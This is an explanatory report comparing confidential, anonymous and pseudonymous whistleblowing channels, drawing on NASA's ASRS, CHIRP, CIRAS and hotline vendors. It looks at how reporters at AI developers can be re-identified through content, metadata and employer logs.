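# Confidential, Anonymous and Pseudonymous Reporting: What Each Protects and What Reporters Should Be Told

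## The three kinds of channel and what each one knows

A reporting channel lets people inside an organisation raise a suspected wrong or danger with someone able to act on it. It may be a meeting with a compliance officer, a telephone hotline, a regulator's inbox, or a web form that an outside company (a hotline vendor) hosts for the employer. The reporter is the person who raises the concern, and the case handler is the person who receives it and decides what happens next.

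Fear of retaliation keeps many people from reporting. Legislators have responded by forbidding retaliation and by letting reporters hide who they are. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies to provide a way to report anonymously. The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 requires confidential internal channels. It lets each member state decide whether organisations must accept anonymous reports (Berendt and Schiffner, *Whistleblower protection in the digital age*, 2022). The EU AI Act extends the directive's protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

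An open report carries the reporter's name for everyone who handles it. The other forms of reporting hide the name, each in its own way:

- A **confidential channel** knows who the reporter is and undertakes not to pass the name on. In the wording of Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*, reporters give their name on the condition that nobody reveals it without their consent.
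- An **anonymous channel** never learns who the reporter is.
- A **pseudonymous channel** does not know the reporter's name but can recognise the same reporter again, usually by a case code: a number, password or phrase with which the reporter returns to read and answer messages. Many channels that vendors sell as "anonymous" are of this kind.

### One report, sent four ways

Suppose an AI developer has committed to testing each new model, before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator on the team that runs these dangerous-capability tests opens the results page for the next release, which six people can access. She finds the previous model's figures copied into it and no logs of a new run, and she believes someone skipped the test.

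She can write to the head of safety under her own name. Some good-practice guides treat this as the ideal, and Transparency International's *Confidentiality* gives the reasons: an organisation can understand and address an open concern more quickly, and with less risk of a climate of mistrust. Transparency International still holds that reporters must have a right to confidentiality, because the risks of reporting fall on them.

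In a confidential channel, the reporter gives her name to an ombudsperson, who records it in a file and promises not to share it. The ombudsperson can call her that evening to ask which page and which run, then request the logs for several recent releases so that the request doesn't single hers out. But as Berendt and Schiffner point out, keeping something confidential means that somebody has authority to know it, so the information is held somewhere, even if only in an ombudsperson's memory.

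If she posts an unsigned letter instead, the case handler can't reply to her. If the handler can't tell which of two test suites she means, the inquiry may stop there. She could also send the tip through a lawyer, which *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends for a future government office. The office would then not know her name, though the lawyer would.

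In a pseudonymous channel, a web form gives her a case code when she submits the report. Two days later she logs in, finds the case handler's question about the test suites and answers it. The case handler knows that the same person wrote both messages but doesn't know her name.

What the host of the form knows depends on metadata, which is data about a message other than its content, such as the network address, device or time. Berendt and Schiffner describe a naïve web form that asks for no name but logs the network address and time of each entry. Combined with the network's own connection records, the address and time identify a single user in most cases.

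The table shows where the name and the metadata end up on each route. Its last column matters because a promise of silence binds the person who made it but does not stop a court or a police force. Writing about Australian law, Ananian Welsh et al (2021) found that government agents can still identify confidential sources, including whistleblowers. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), an analysis of why whistleblowing is hard, notes that a source who proves their identity electronically often leaves the recipient with digital evidence that someone might later seize.

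| Channel | Who holds the name | Who holds the metadata | Whom someone could force to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The case handler and everyone who sees the report | The employer's mail and document systems | Nobody needs forcing: the name is on the report |
| Confidential | The case handler and anyone with access to the case file, including a vendor that takes the name | The employer or vendor whose system carried the message | The case handler, the vendor and anyone else who keeps the file |
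| Anonymous, direct | The reporter alone | The channel, if its system logs anything; the employer, if the reporter used its devices or network | The channel can give up only the text and any logs; network operators can give up theirs |
| Anonymous, through a lawyer | The lawyer | The lawyer's phone and mail providers; the employer, as above | The lawyer, within the limits of legal privilege |
| Pseudonymous | The reporter alone; the channel has a case code | The vendor or host, for every visit with the code; the employer, as above | The vendor or host, for the whole exchange of messages and any logs |

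The employer can appear in the metadata column for every route. It also has records that no channel controls, such as the log of who opened the results page, and it can usually search its own systems without a court order. The evaluator's choice of device may therefore matter as much as their choice of channel.

### Knowing, promising and inferring

In everyday talk, people use "anonymous reporting" without distinguishing what a channel's operators know about the reporter's identity, what they promise not to disclose, and what others can work out for themselves.

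Confidentiality is a promise by someone who knows the reporter's identity not to reveal it. Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, a reference text for internet engineers, define "identity confidentiality" as the state in which only the recipient can identify the person. Gossip, a break-in or a court order can end that state. Strict anonymity needs no such promise, because nobody running the channel knows who the reporter is. Berendt and Schiffner observe that abuses of trust routinely break confidentiality, and that anonymity technology tries to remove the need to trust anyone. They add that it never fully succeeds, because it always relies on some assumption that the machines between sender and recipient can be trusted.

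The philosopher Frederick Elliston's *Anonymity and whistleblowing* (1982) distinguishes anonymity from the related concepts of secrecy and privacy. If we apply this distinction to reporting channels, confidentiality is a form of secrecy, in which two people share a fact and one agrees to keep it from a third. When a report is anonymous, people know that someone made it but not who.

Elliston then defended anonymous whistleblowing by its social benefits, chiefly that it gets wrongs put right. In another paper from the same year, quoted by Berendt and Schiffner, he answered the objection that accused people have a right to face their accuser. He replied that their right is to protection from false accusations, and that a proper investigation with published results secures it without revealing the reporter's name. He called the demand to step forward "a bully's challenge when issued by the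 powerful". His reply works best where the facts can be established without the witness, as in the evaluator's case, where an investigator can check whether the logs of a new test run exist. It works less well where the case rests on one person's word and the case handler cannot question that person, which is a reason to let anonymous reporters come back with a case code.

Other people may still work out who the reporter is, whether the channel has promised to keep the name confidential or never knew it. Once the head of evaluations hears that someone has asked about the results page, he or she can easily go through the list of six. Identifying the reporter this way, without the channel disclosing the name, is called re-identification. Berendt and Schiffner think the largest problem may be the content of the report itself, because it shows who could have known such a thing. They call this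 "epistemic non-anonymisability".

The case handler's response to a report can also reveal who made it. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an employee who reports to an independent auditor, who then promptly investigates the employer. The employer never sees the report, but if few employees had access to the facts, the audit itself suggests who reported.

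### Anonymous to whom?

Privacy researchers describe this kind of exposure in terms of an anonymity set. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines anonymity as not being identifiable within a set of subjects, called the anonymity set. For a report, the set is everyone who could have made it, as far as a given observer can tell. An observer is anyone trying to work out who made the report, such as a manager, a colleague, a security team or a court.

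The words "as far as a given observer can tell" are essential to the definition. Pfitzmann and Hansen note that anonymity is always relative to an attacker because the set depends on what the attacker knows, and Cooper and colleagues define the set from the perspective of a particular observer. The evaluator's report therefore has several anonymity sets at once. A regulator who knows only that it came from inside the company might have two thousand candidates. The head of evaluations, who knows who can open the page, has six, and a colleague at the next desk who heard the evaluator grumble about copied figures on Tuesday has only one. The channel did the same thing in all three cases, so it makes little sense to call the report anonymous without saying to whom.

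Pfitzmann and Hansen draw out two consequences that bear on reporters. Observers do not forget, so the anonymity set for a given report normally only shrinks as details come out. And a large set does little for someone whom the observer already suspects: adding a thousand unlikely people leaves the "likely suspects" where they were. (A later section turns this into an estimate of risk.)

Many reporters are likely suspects before they use an outside channel. According to the Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project*, more than 95 percent of whistleblowers first try to solve the problem internally, so their "fingerprints" are already on the information by the time they go outside. If one of six evaluators has asked in a team meeting why the logs are missing, that evaluator is a more likely suspect than the other five.

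The engineering definitions apply only partly to workplace reporting. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume for most of their text that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. That simplification is sensible for designing networks, but it is the assumption most likely to fail in the workplace.

An observer may also only suspect who the reporter is. The National Communication Association's *Whistleblowing, anonymity, and the Norwegian National Lottery* concerns a whistleblower whose identity stayed secret for 29 months, though some people had a hunch. If a hunch is wrong, a colleague who reported nothing comes under suspicion.

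### How the words get mixed up

Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* notes that people often confuse the two terms. Its definitions leave out pseudonymous reporting and treat anonymous reporters as people the organisation usually cannot reach after they report, which is untrue of any system with a case code.

Berendt and Schiffner give more serious examples, including a vendor that advertises its system as "completely anonymous". They found that most commercial providers claim both to take anonymous reports and to offer a way to write back to the reporter, without explaining how. The system may only hand out a token and avoid logging network addresses, which is weak protection against someone intercepting the traffic. A case code does not by itself expose anyone, and in a careful design it can link messages to each other without linking them to the sender.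 But a channel that allows replies to the reporter is pseudonymous, even if the vendor calls it anonymous.

The other example comes from a 2019 report by Italy's anti-corruption agency, ANAC, which said that administrations generally process anonymous reports while bearing in mind that "there is no whistleblower to protect". Berendt and Schiffner allow that this may be clumsy wording. Taken literally, it is wrong, because the EU directive protects people who report anonymously and are later identified, provided they meet its ordinary conditions. The mistake could also do damage inside an organisation, because European data protection law covers pseudonymous but not anonymous data. A case handler who trusts the label "anonymous" might assume the logs and messages are not personal data and guard them badly.

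Some organisations distinguish confidentiality from anonymity. London's Metropolitan Police promises confidentiality and refers people who want anonymity to the charity Crimestoppers, according to *The Future of Crime Reporting*. The Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO) for Scotland's health service also recognises a case in between, which *Anonymity and unnamed concerns* calls an "unnamed concern": somebody knows who raised it, but the reporter does not want the name recorded. In this report's terms, that is confidential reporting without a written name. The organisation cannot handle such a concern under the national standards, and the reporter cannot take it to the INWO later.

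### Why this matters to staff at AI developers

Often only a handful of people at an AI developer know the facts worth reporting. Richter and Kusner expect employees and contractors to see many of the risks of advanced AI before auditors, regulators or the public do, and *Snitches Get Stitches* warns that most whistleblowers are in "tiny anonymity sets". It is less clear how many reporters want to hide their names. The National Communication Association cites a rise in the share of US whistleblowers who did, from 24% in 1980 to 58% in 2010. Only 13% sought anonymity in the sample behind *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, but that low figure seems to reflect sampling bias and the distress of the people involved.

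The question became more pressing in autumn 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), published on 1 October, quoted the company's statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers disputed the dismissals in an open letter. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report of 9 October, gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI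 had brought in to investigate a security incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune opinion article by Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), gives more of the researchers' account. Turner, Scorah and Koch are interested parties who say they have worked inside a frontier lab and help AI whistleblowers speak out. The article quotes the letter's denial that the three researchers dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. It also includes Wang's explanation that she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes.

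No anonymous reporter was unmasked here, and no channel broke a promise to the researchers. None of these accounts mentions an anonymous report, the researchers signed their letter, and Korbak says his contact with METR was part of his work. The dismissals matter here because of their effect on colleagues, who the researchers feared would become less willing to disagree openly about safety. OpenAI investigated how particular employees had handled sensitive information and dismissed them based on what it found. An evaluator who has just found copied figures on a results page will want to know what a similar investigation would find about her.

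## Running a confidential channel

Staff who run a confidential channel receive the reporter's name, which is what reporters most want to hide, so the channel's value depends on how staff treat that name from the moment it arrives. The best-documented example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA, the US space agency, has run since April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others use it to report unsafe events, often including their own mistakes.

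The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is not a template for everything that staff at an AI developer might report. Hooey (2021), who directs ASRS, states in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* that it is not a whistleblowing system. But few channels have published as exact an account of what they do with a reporter's name, and ASRS has operated for fifty years.

### Why the reports go to NASA

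In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) it had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

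The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, started its own reporting programme in 1975 and had received no reports after six months. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, tells the story in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else had to receive the reports. The FAA agreed to pay for a system that NASA would run. NASA already employed researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to punish pilots.

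A lack of reports in a new programme's first six months doesn't prove that pilots feared the regulator, but it is consistent with the FAA's reason for involving NASA. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the scheme, the FAA explains that having NASA receive and analyse the raw reports would hide the reporter's identity and so bring in more information. NASA also bars analysts, researchers and managers at the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

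### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and Hooey's slides describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The reporter fills in a form, nearly always online. The top part is the identification strip, with spaces for a name, a postal address, telephone numbers, and the date and type of event. The reporter's own account goes below it.
2. Staff stamp the report with the date and time of receipt, and two analysts screen it within five working days. They look for accidents and crimes, which they must handle differently, and for hazards that call for a quick warning. NASA strips the identifying details from any warning before sending it to the FAA, an airport or whoever else can fix the problem.
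3. If something in the account is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter and add the answer to the record.
4. Analysts take out the names and anything else that could reveal the reporter indirectly. Hooey describes this as manual work that depends on context. They make dates and times less exact, for example, and airports become "ZZZ", which AOPA describes as an in-joke among pilots.
5. NASA posts the stamped strip back to the reporter and keeps no copy, on paper or in its computers.
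6. After a final check, the stripped record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original report. The record has a number, but nobody can trace the number back to the reporter.

Most reports never get as far as the database. AOPA put the share that did at about 7 percent.

NASA has to phone a reporter before returning the identification strip, because afterwards nobody at NASA knows whom to call. The reporter is exposed until the strip goes back. NASA also runs a similar scheme for railways, and its *Tips For Excellent Reporting* asks railway reporters to return an analyst's call within three days so that the strip can go back quickly. In aviation, an earlier version of the rules, FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, said NASA would normally remove identifying details within 72 hours if it had no further questions. The current circular says only "within a timely manner", so reporters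 no longer have a published limit to rely on.

### Why it asks for a name at all

One reason is that an analyst can telephone the reporter. A pilot writing late at night may leave out the detail that explains the event, and the analyst can get it in a two-minute call.

The other reason is that the stamped strip is the pilot's proof of having reported to NASA. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a violation if the pilot can prove that they reported it within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so the pilot alone decides whether the FAA sees it.

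Channels outside aviation could copy ASRS's practice of giving reporters proof of their reports and keeping no copy. An employee who suffers retaliation may later need to show that she made a report, and when. Other people can demand that proof if the channel keeps it, but she may have no case if the channel destroys it without first giving it to her. The drawback is that she has to keep a document that identifies her somewhere her employer cannot find it.

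### Volumes, and the record on breaches

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. According to NASA, by April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total and was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month.

Two things besides confidentiality contribute to these numbers. The first is the waiver of penalties. AOPA calls it a myth that most people file to get the waiver, and points out that about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with infractions, but that leaves more than half that might. *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, which Connell wrote after 23 years of the programme, explains the low number of reports from air traffic controllers partly by their having less to gain from the waiver, although NASA protected their names in the same way.

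Airlines also send in most of the reports. NASA estimates in its 2025 *Supporting Statement* that 107,100 of the 126,000 reports it expects in a year will come through airlines, which collect reports on their own forms and forward selected data. NASA can keep those reporters' names from the FAA and the public, but it can't hide a report from an employer that has already read it.

The FAA's 2021 circular records no breaches under NASA's management, and NASA tells prospective reporters that ASRS has never breached a reporter's identity. Both statements come from the people who run or fund the programme, but they still deserve some weight. Connell notes that a significant event can attract enforcement officials, news media and lawyers. With that many interested parties over fifty years, a leak from the files would probably have become public.

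The record leaves out re-identification. If a chief pilot reads an account stripped of identifying details in the public database and recognises the flight, ASRS has not breached confidentiality, but the reporter is just as exposed as if it had. NASA would probably not hear of it, because by then it has no way to contact the reporter.

### The exceptions and the wording of the form

NASA does pass on some names. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples. It sends reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. In both cases, NASA sends the report without first removing identifying details.

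To keep people out of this trap, NASA prints a warning in capitals at the top of the form not to report aircraft accidents and criminal activities there. This is good design because people see the warning before they write anything. Some risk remains, however. Connell explains that the authorities often have not decided whether an event counts as an accident by the time the ten-day limit runs out, and that the usual advice to pilots is "When in doubt, fill it out". A pilot who follows this advice may report something that later turns out to fall outside the programme.

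Just below the warning, NASA promises to remove all identities "to assure complete reporter anonymity". It adds, beside the blanks for a name and telephone numbers, that "no record will be kept of your identity". ASRS is a confidential channel, since NASA knows who the reporter is until it returns the strip. The promise fairly describes the record only after that point, and it is wrong altogether for a report of a crime or an accident.

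This loose wording probably does little harm in aviation, because anyone who writes their telephone number on a form can see that somebody will read it, and few pilots report drug trafficking. An AI developer that borrowed the wording and the exceptions would give reporters a much weaker promise. Skipping a safety test may be illegal, particularly if the company has told a regulator that it ran the test. An exception for "criminal activities" could then cover the most important reports, and the people who sent them would lose their protection because they had found something serious.

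### Who sees the name, and for how long

Two British schemes are set up differently. CHIRP is a charity that takes confidential reports from people in aviation and shipping, and the UK's aviation regulator pays for the aviation side. CIRAS began at the train operator ScotRail in 1996. According to CIRAS's *Representatives' Handbook* (2016), every mainline rail company in the UK had to join after a fatal crash at Ladbroke Grove in 1999. CIRAS has since expanded to other kinds of transport.

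| | ASRS | CHIRP | CIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the name | Programme staff | The team member handling the report | The reporting analysts |
| When staff delete it | After analysis, when the strip goes back | When they close the report, after telling the reporter the outcome | When they no longer need it to handle the concern |
| What the reporter controls | Whether to show anyone the strip | Whether the concern goes to an outside body, and whether CHIRP publishes it | Whether to go ahead after talking to an analyst |

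All three limit how many people know who the reporter is. CHIRP goes furthest, because the volunteer experts on its advisory boards comment on every report without learning who made it. The same division would work inside a company, where an engineer, a lawyer or a board member can judge whether a results page looks copied without knowing who reported it.

The schemes differ more on timing. ASRS can delete names early because, apart from its alerts, nobody investigates or verifies the reports. Once the analyst has made the telephone call, NASA needs nothing more from the reporter. CHIRP has to hold the name for longer because it takes up individual concerns with the organisation responsible and reports back. According to CHIRP's *What we do*, staff delete the personal details at the end of the process and can no longer contact the reporter, but the reporter can still contact them by quoting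 the report's reference number. From then on, the channel is close to a pseudonymous one.

An AI developer would need to work more like CHIRP. When an evaluator reports a skipped test, looking into it takes weeks and raises new questions, and she will want to know the outcome. The drawback is that a file with her name in it exists for all that time.

### Deleting the name before anyone asks for it

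ASRS also has legal protection. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. The FAA has also undertaken not to seek reporters' identities, but the circular containing that commitment is, by its own terms, not legally binding. When someone files a freedom-of-information request, NASA relies on exemptions for personal privacy and internal deliberations. These protections may not persuade a judge in a private lawsuit, but that hardly matters once NASA has mailed the identification strip back to the reporter, because it then no longer has the reporter's name.

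Deleting names works as a safeguard only if staff do it before a subpoena arrives or they can see a lawsuit coming. After that, destroying the file may itself be an offence, and it will look like a cover-up in any case. Staff therefore have to write down a fixed deletion schedule in advance and apply it to every report.

The deletion schedule also has to cover every copy of the reporter's name. At a company, the name may be in the case file, the case handler's inbox, a calendar invitation, telephone records, backups and the hotline vendor's database. If the channel deletes only the case file, its own staff will have more trouble finding the name, but a court could still obtain it almost as easily as before.

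### Who approves the text

Removing a reporter's name is easy, but removing other details that could identify them is difficult, and CIRAS has thought about this more carefully than most. Its analysts never include job titles, and they mention a location only if enough people work there. If the reporter has already complained internally, the analyst asks how they worded the complaint to avoid repeating that wording. According to CIRAS's *Protecting your identity*, the company gets renamed screenshots of any photographs, never the original files.

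CIRAS's analysts interview the reporter and then write the report, but CIRAS does not describe asking the reporter to approve the text. CHIRP asks for the reporter's consent before it takes a concern to anyone outside CHIRP, and again before it publishes. But a reporter who agrees to share a concern can still be identified by one sentence in the report.

Showing the reporter the exact text of the draft takes little effort and can catch identifying details that the analyst would miss. The analyst knows which details usually give people away, but only the reporter knows that she used the phrase "stale figures" in a meeting last week, or that she is the only person who opens a particular page on Sundays. It would help to ask her who would recognise her from the draft, rather than whether she is happy with it, because she may say yes to the second question just to be polite.

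When no wording would protect the reporter's identity, CIRAS declines to forward the concern and suggests other places to take it. According to the 2016 handbook, this happens often, and even when a concern is forwarded, the company can find it hard to investigate what is left after analysts remove places, times and specific incidents.

The evaluator from the first section would face both problems. If a case handler removes the model, the test and the date, all that remains is a claim that somebody may have skipped something, which nobody can check. If the handler leaves them in, the head of evaluations can narrow the source to the six people who can open the results page. Under CIRAS's rule the concern would then go no further, which protects her but means the model may be released untested.

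CIRAS's rule makes sense for a scheme whose reports are mostly about fatigue, training and working practices, because another worker can often raise the same concern later. It makes less sense for a rare and serious danger that only a few people can see. In that case, the channel would do better to explain the risk to the reporter, show her the exact text and let her decide whether to send it. CHIRP's rule is closer to this because the decision depends on the reporter's consent.

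### How a confidential channel fails

The most common failure is careless sharing. A case handler forwards the original email instead of a summary, or brings in a colleague from human resources who then mentions the report to a manager. Transparency International warns that confidentiality gets harder to keep as more people learn of a report. Operators can catch some of this by logging everyone who opens the case file and having someone outside the case read the log. They can also test the channel by filing a report under an invented name and watching where the name turns up.

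In slides about CIRAS published by the FRA, the US railway regulator, the presenter says that quite a few early reports came from people checking whether the scheme was really confidential. The presenter also warns of local managers monitoring the supply of paper forms. Similarly, a company manager can check the record of who visited the reporting page on the internal network without using the reporting channel itself.

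Reporters sometimes reveal their own identity by telling others that they have made a report. CIRAS advises people not to tell anyone that they have been in touch, even if they don't mind being known, partly because colleagues who hear of it may trust the service less. But its claim that a few simple tips "will guarantee your confidentiality for good" goes too far, because no tip can stop a manager from guessing who made a report.

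Compelled disclosure is easier to notice because it usually starts with a letter from a lawyer, but by then it is late to prepare. Statutes protect the names of some reporters, but the protection varies and often has exceptions. The person in charge of a channel should always know which names the staff would have to produce if an order arrived that day. If those names include people whose cases closed two years ago, the deletion schedule isn't working.

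Channels are most likely to miss the failure that Richter and Kusner describe, an investigation that points to the reporter's identity. A request for the logs of one test run on one date can be enough to identify her, and the channel's own files will not show that this has happened. The signs appear among her colleagues, when someone asks whether she made the report or she stops being invited to a meeting she used to attend.

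So staff have to ask the reporter, and the natural time is just before they delete her details, when they can still reach her and people have had time to react. CIRAS already asks reporters for feedback on the process at that stage, and could add a question about whether anyone has guessed who made the report. Retaliation can come later, for instance in the next pay review, but checking for it months later would mean keeping her name for months, which brings back the risk that deletion was supposed to remove. Leaving her a reference number and a way to call, as CHIRP does, is a reasonable compromise.

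A fall in the number of reports can also be a sign that people have lost trust in the channel, but it may take a long time to appear, and a small company may receive too few reports to tell.

### New York's portal for AI workers

Staff at AI developers can also report to a state enforcement office. In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged them to report unsafe or illegal practices confidentially through her office's secure whistleblower portal. The portal also accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Laguerre (2026), in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*, describes the portal as newly opened.

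Two months later James announced a unit whose work includes AI safety enforcement. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the unit will enforce the new requirements for developers that take effect in January 2027. The office that receives the reports therefore also enforces the rules, the arrangement the pilots' union refused in 1975.

The union's objection is weaker here. Pilots were reporting their own errors to the agency that could take away their licences, whereas the evaluator is reporting her employer, and she has reason to fear her employer, not the office. An enforcement office can also do something about a skipped test, while ASRS can only alert others, who may not act. An engineer who helped to skip the test is in much the same position as the pilots, and would be wise to see a lawyer before giving the office their name.

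The evaluator's choice between the portal's two options depends largely on follow-up. If she withholds her name, an investigator can ask her questions only if the portal lets her return to read them, as the EU AI Office's tool does. She should find out whether the portal allows this before she submits anything.

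## Running a channel that never learns the name

The operators of an anonymous channel have to keep the reporter's name from reaching them, rather than guard or delete it afterwards. Leaving the name field off the form is easy but not enough, because the web page, network, device or telephone used to make a report can also identify the reporter, as can any attached file.

U4's *Overview of whistleblowing software*, a 2020 guide for anti-corruption agencies, lists the people who might pick up such a trace, including whoever controls the network the reporter writes from, the person who receives the report, the server's administrator, and outsiders who try to break in.

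### Where the traces are

If the form sits behind the company's own login, the employer can tell who opened it, even if the reporter types nothing. A well-run channel therefore keeps the form outside that login, asks for no registration and makes every field optional except the account of what happened. Team, job title and office can together identify one person. GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop, two free, open-source systems, work without registration. Mobile apps are riskier. U4 points out that people often need an email address to download one, and that having it on a phone may arouse suspicion.

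Any web server receives the network address of whatever contacts it, because it needs somewhere to send the reply. The hotline vendor can choose not to record the address, but the company that hosts the vendor's servers may keep its own logs. The reporter's internet provider can match the address to a customer. The usual remedy is Tor, a free network that passes traffic through a chain of relays, so that the server receives only the last relay's address.

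SecureDrop accepts reports only through Tor. GlobaLeaks also accepts them over an ordinary encrypted web connection, but it labels those reports "confidential", reserves "anonymous" for reports sent through Tor, and warns visitors who aren't using Tor. These labels are more careful than those Berendt and Schiffner found among commercial vendors. In an office, though, the only laptop using Tor may stand out more than one visiting an ordinary website.

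An attached document may name its author, and a photograph may record where it was taken. U4 cites the case of John McAfee, whom police caught after journalists took a picture whose metadata contained his GPS coordinates. EthicsPortal, a small hotline vendor, removes location and author data from uploads, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Any channel should do this before a case handler opens the file. This won't remove a user name visible in a screenshot, and the employer's document system may still show who exported the file. Reporters are often safer describing where the evidence is and letting the case handler fetch a fresh copy. The evaluator doesn't need to attach the results page if she can say which release it belongs to.

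The telephone company records which number called the hotline and when. The hotline vendor may have the number too. On US toll-free lines, the recipient pays for the call and can generally see the caller's number even if the caller has withheld it. A colleague or voice-recognition software might also identify the caller's voice from a recording. A well-run line makes no recordings, hides callers' numbers from its operators, and passes on a summary in the operator's own words.

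Some vendors have recently begun running reports through large language models, which adds another place where a trace can end up. EthicsPortal's *Whistleblower reports do not belong inside an LLM* (2026) counts seven platforms sold in the EU that do this, for instance to summarise reports or transcribe calls, and finds that only one names the company supplying the model. EthicsPortal competes with these platforms, so its article is best treated as a reason to ask one's own vendor whether it uses such a model and who supplies it. An AI developer has a particular reason to ask, because it could itself be the supplier.

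### When the employer's own records show the visit

A channel can do all of this properly and still leave the reporter exposed if she writes on her employer's device. Encryption protects a message on its way to the vendor, but monitoring software on a company laptop may still record the sites she visits, the files she opens or what is on her screen.

Wake Forest University's published list of questions about its hotline, which uses NAVEX's EthicsPoint system, includes whether a work computer's log of every site visited will identify the reporter. The answer is that NAVEX keeps no connection logs with network addresses, "so no information linking your PC to EthicsPoint is available". This covers only the vendor's logs, although the question was about the employer's. The university also suggests that anyone who feels uncomfortable use a computer outside work, which is good advice, but it doesn't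 explain that the employer's log is the reason to follow it.

The wording seems to be standard, since EthicsPoint gives nearly the same answer on another client's page, and so does the University of Central Florida. It matters to AI staff because Anthropic uses NAVEX for anonymous reports, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies.

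Suppose the evaluator files her report from her work laptop at about ten in the evening. The company's log may show that her machine connected to the hotline's site at 21:40 and stayed for 25 minutes, even if it doesn't show what she wrote. If the vendor then passes on a report stamped 22:05, anyone with access to both records can match them. EthicsPoint's *Frequently asked questions* says that fewer than 12% of reports arrive during business hours, and treats this as a sign that many people use other computers. Business hours make up about a quarter of the week, so the figure does suggest that people wait until they are out of the office, but many of them will have taken their work laptops home.

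Traces can build up before an employee files a report. AIWI's *AI Companies* repeats a former insider's account that managers were automatically told who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. Some links in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lead straight to the vendor's site, but one is an internal shortcut, which a company's own servers usually resolve. An employee who clicks it may leave a record with the employer before reaching the vendor's site.

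Such records have also become easy to search. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report in The Information, OpenAI's security team feeds news articles about the company into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack and email. The system then suggests who had access to the published facts. It is unclear whether it has caught anyone. The article concerns leaks to the press and doesn't suggest that OpenAI has used the system on reports from its own hotline, but the same search would work on the text of a hotline report.

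The operators of a channel can't remove the employer's logs, but they can make them less useful for identifying reporters. The vendor can tell the employer only the week in which a report was submitted. The employer can exclude the hotline's address from network logging and forbid its security staff to search for visits. It can also put the link on a page that everyone has to open once a year, so that a record of opening the page is weak evidence that someone made a report. Reporters still need a plain instruction, placed before the form, to use a personal device on a network the employer doesn't run.

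### Three grades of not knowing

Operators describe their ignorance in three ways that sound alike, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence for it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We delete it" | The operator holds the trace for a while | A written schedule, and an auditor's check of logs and backups | A court order or break-in comes before the deletion date |
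| "We do not collect it" | The trace arrives but nobody stores it | A contract term with the vendor, and settings that an auditor has inspected | Someone changes a setting, or a hosting company keeps its own log |
| "We cannot obtain it" | The trace never reaches the operator in usable form | The architecture: open code, Tor-only access, independent testing | The design has a flaw, or the trace exists somewhere else |

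Vendors and employers often mix the grades. EthicsPoint's statement that it keeps no connection logs belongs to the second grade. EthicsPoint also says it is "contractually committed not to pursue a reporter's identity", a welcome promise that would be unnecessary if pursuit were impossible. UCF says in one answer that EthicsPoint generates no such logs and in the next that the system "strips away internet addresses", which implies that it receives the addresses first.

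It also helps to check whom a promise of anonymity covers. OpenAI tells staff that it has no way to access the metadata of anonymous reports. That can be true even if the vendor holds the metadata, in which case the protection depends on OpenAI's contract with the vendor and on how the vendor would respond to a court order. EthicsPortal goes further and asserts that "no technical mechanism" exists to trace an anonymous report to a person, but it can vouch only for its own servers, not for the reporter's laptop.

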